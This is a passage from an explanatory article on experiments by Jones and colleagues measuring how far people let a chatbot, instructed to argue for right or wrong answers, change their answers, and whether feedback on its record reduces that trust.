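| Experiment | Average confidence in first answer | Learned the right answers as they went? | Chatbot always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 95% | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | No | 38% | – | 48% |
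| 4 | 90% | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

When people learned the right answers, they relied less on a chatbot with a bad record. Without this feedback, the record made no detectable difference. In the third experiment, the chatbot that had always been wrong persuaded 48% of people and the one that had always been right persuaded 38%, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

In the third experiment, the fifth question was the one each participant had been most confidently right about, and on that question the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. The 67% therefore gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. Their trust was reasonable, because the chatbot had just been right four times. The third experiment also randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, which makes it a fairer test of feedback than comparing the first experiment with the second.

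Much of the chatbot's influence came from its arguments. Some participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line message stating the supposed answer. On the fifth question, 17% of them switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and is lost rather than gained. In the fourth experiment, the chatbot persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it on the first question, before it had any record. By the fifth question, a chatbot with a perfect record persuaded 90%, which was not significantly higher. But the chatbot was right more often on the first question than on the fifth. When the researchers compared questions on which it was equally likely to be right, the figure rose from 74% to 90%. A good record may therefore build some trust too.

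#### When the truth had an advantage

Jones and colleagues also combined the experiments to see whether the chatbot was more persuasive when it argued for the truth. For people who were 50% confident in their first answer, arguing for the truth gave the chatbot an advantage of only about one percentage point. For people who were 90% confident, the advantage was about 17 points, mainly because those who were confidently right were harder to persuade.

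However, confidence is an unreliable guide. People were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence, partly because the researchers chose questions that people often get wrong. People who rated themselves more expert in a subject were somewhat more accurate at first but no better at resisting the chatbot. Only 3% of the expertise ratings were "advanced", so this result shows little about real experts.

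Participants sometimes resisted a false argument without becoming warier of the chatbot. In the third experiment, when participants who got no feedback disagreed with the chatbot on the first four questions, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it argued for the truth and 48% if it argued for a falsehood. Yet those who had heard only false arguments were no harder to persuade on the fifth question.

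This is the closest thing to a test of Crichton's idea that people notice errors on one subject and then trust the same source on the next. It is imperfect because the questions were all similar, few participants were specialists, and participants may have remained unsure whether the chatbot had been wrong.

#### Chatbots and human advisers

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. Across all five questions, people ended up with the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. On the fifth question, a perfect record made the chatbot more persuasive but made no significant difference for human advisers, who persuaded 51% of people when their record was perfect and 45% when it was mixed.

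These human advisers were strangers with no special knowledge, and they often had to argue against their own answers. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the chatbot's. Even when they argued for the correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the chatbot. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people would prefer a chatbot's advice to a doctor's or a librarian's.

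Human advisers were also much more persuasive when they argued for the truth (65%) than for falsehoods (33%). The chatbot's figures were 78% and 63%, a difference that could be due to chance. Humans did worst when they had to defend a false answer they believed was false.

#### Rare errors

Chatbot errors are rarer in ordinary use than in experiments where the chatbot is told to give four wrong answers in a row, which makes them harder to learn from. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, a user who finds out whether four of its answers were right has an 81% chance (0.95⁴) of seeing no errors. The experiments also paid nothing for right answers, and they lasted a single session, so they don't show what people learn over months of use.

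### How a familiar topic can supply feedback

People who know a topic may not need anyone to tell them the right answers, because they can check the chatbot's answers against what they know. Jones and colleagues didn't compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones, so this is an inference, but a simple calculation shows why it is plausible.

The formula in the section on topics people know gives the share of two-option questions on which a user and a chatbot disagree when their errors are independent; they agree on the rest. The table uses the formula to compare a good chatbot with a poor one.

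| User's own accuracy | Agreement with a chatbot that is right 95% of the time | Agreement with a chatbot that is right 60% of the time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 58% | 28 points |
| 70% | 68% | 54% | 14 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

A user who is right 90% of the time would soon notice that she disagrees with the poor chatbot far more often than with the better one. A user who can only guess would agree with both equally often, so she could not use agreement to tell which is better.

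Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that each participant was right on two and wrong on two. Participants felt confident, but they were right only as often as someone guessing would be. A chatbot that was always right and one that was always wrong would therefore each agree with them exactly twice. Without feedback, participants could tell the two apart only by the quality of the arguments. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this balance may have prevented participants from learning. People who really know a topic might do better than the second and third experiments suggest.

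Familiarity with a topic can also lead people to misjudge a chatbot's reliability. If someone holds so many misconceptions about a topic that they are right only 30% of the time, they will agree with the good chatbot on 32% of questions and the poor one on 46%, so the poor one will seem more reliable. Experts who give too little weight to advice may also blame the chatbot for a disagreement when the mistake is theirs.

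On unfamiliar topics, people need outside feedback to learn that an answer was wrong, and everyday events reveal only some errors. If a chatbot says applications close on Friday but they really close on Monday, a user who applies on Thursday will never learn of the mistake. She will discover it if the deadline was Wednesday, but too late to apply. Because many harmless errors go unnoticed, a chatbot's record can look better to her than it is.

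Checking one answer therefore also provides information about the chatbot's other answers, a benefit that the formula at the start of the section leaves out. If the user opens the agency's page and finds that the chatbot took the Friday deadline from last year's notice, she has good reason to check the next deadline it gives her, even one from an agency she knows nothing about.
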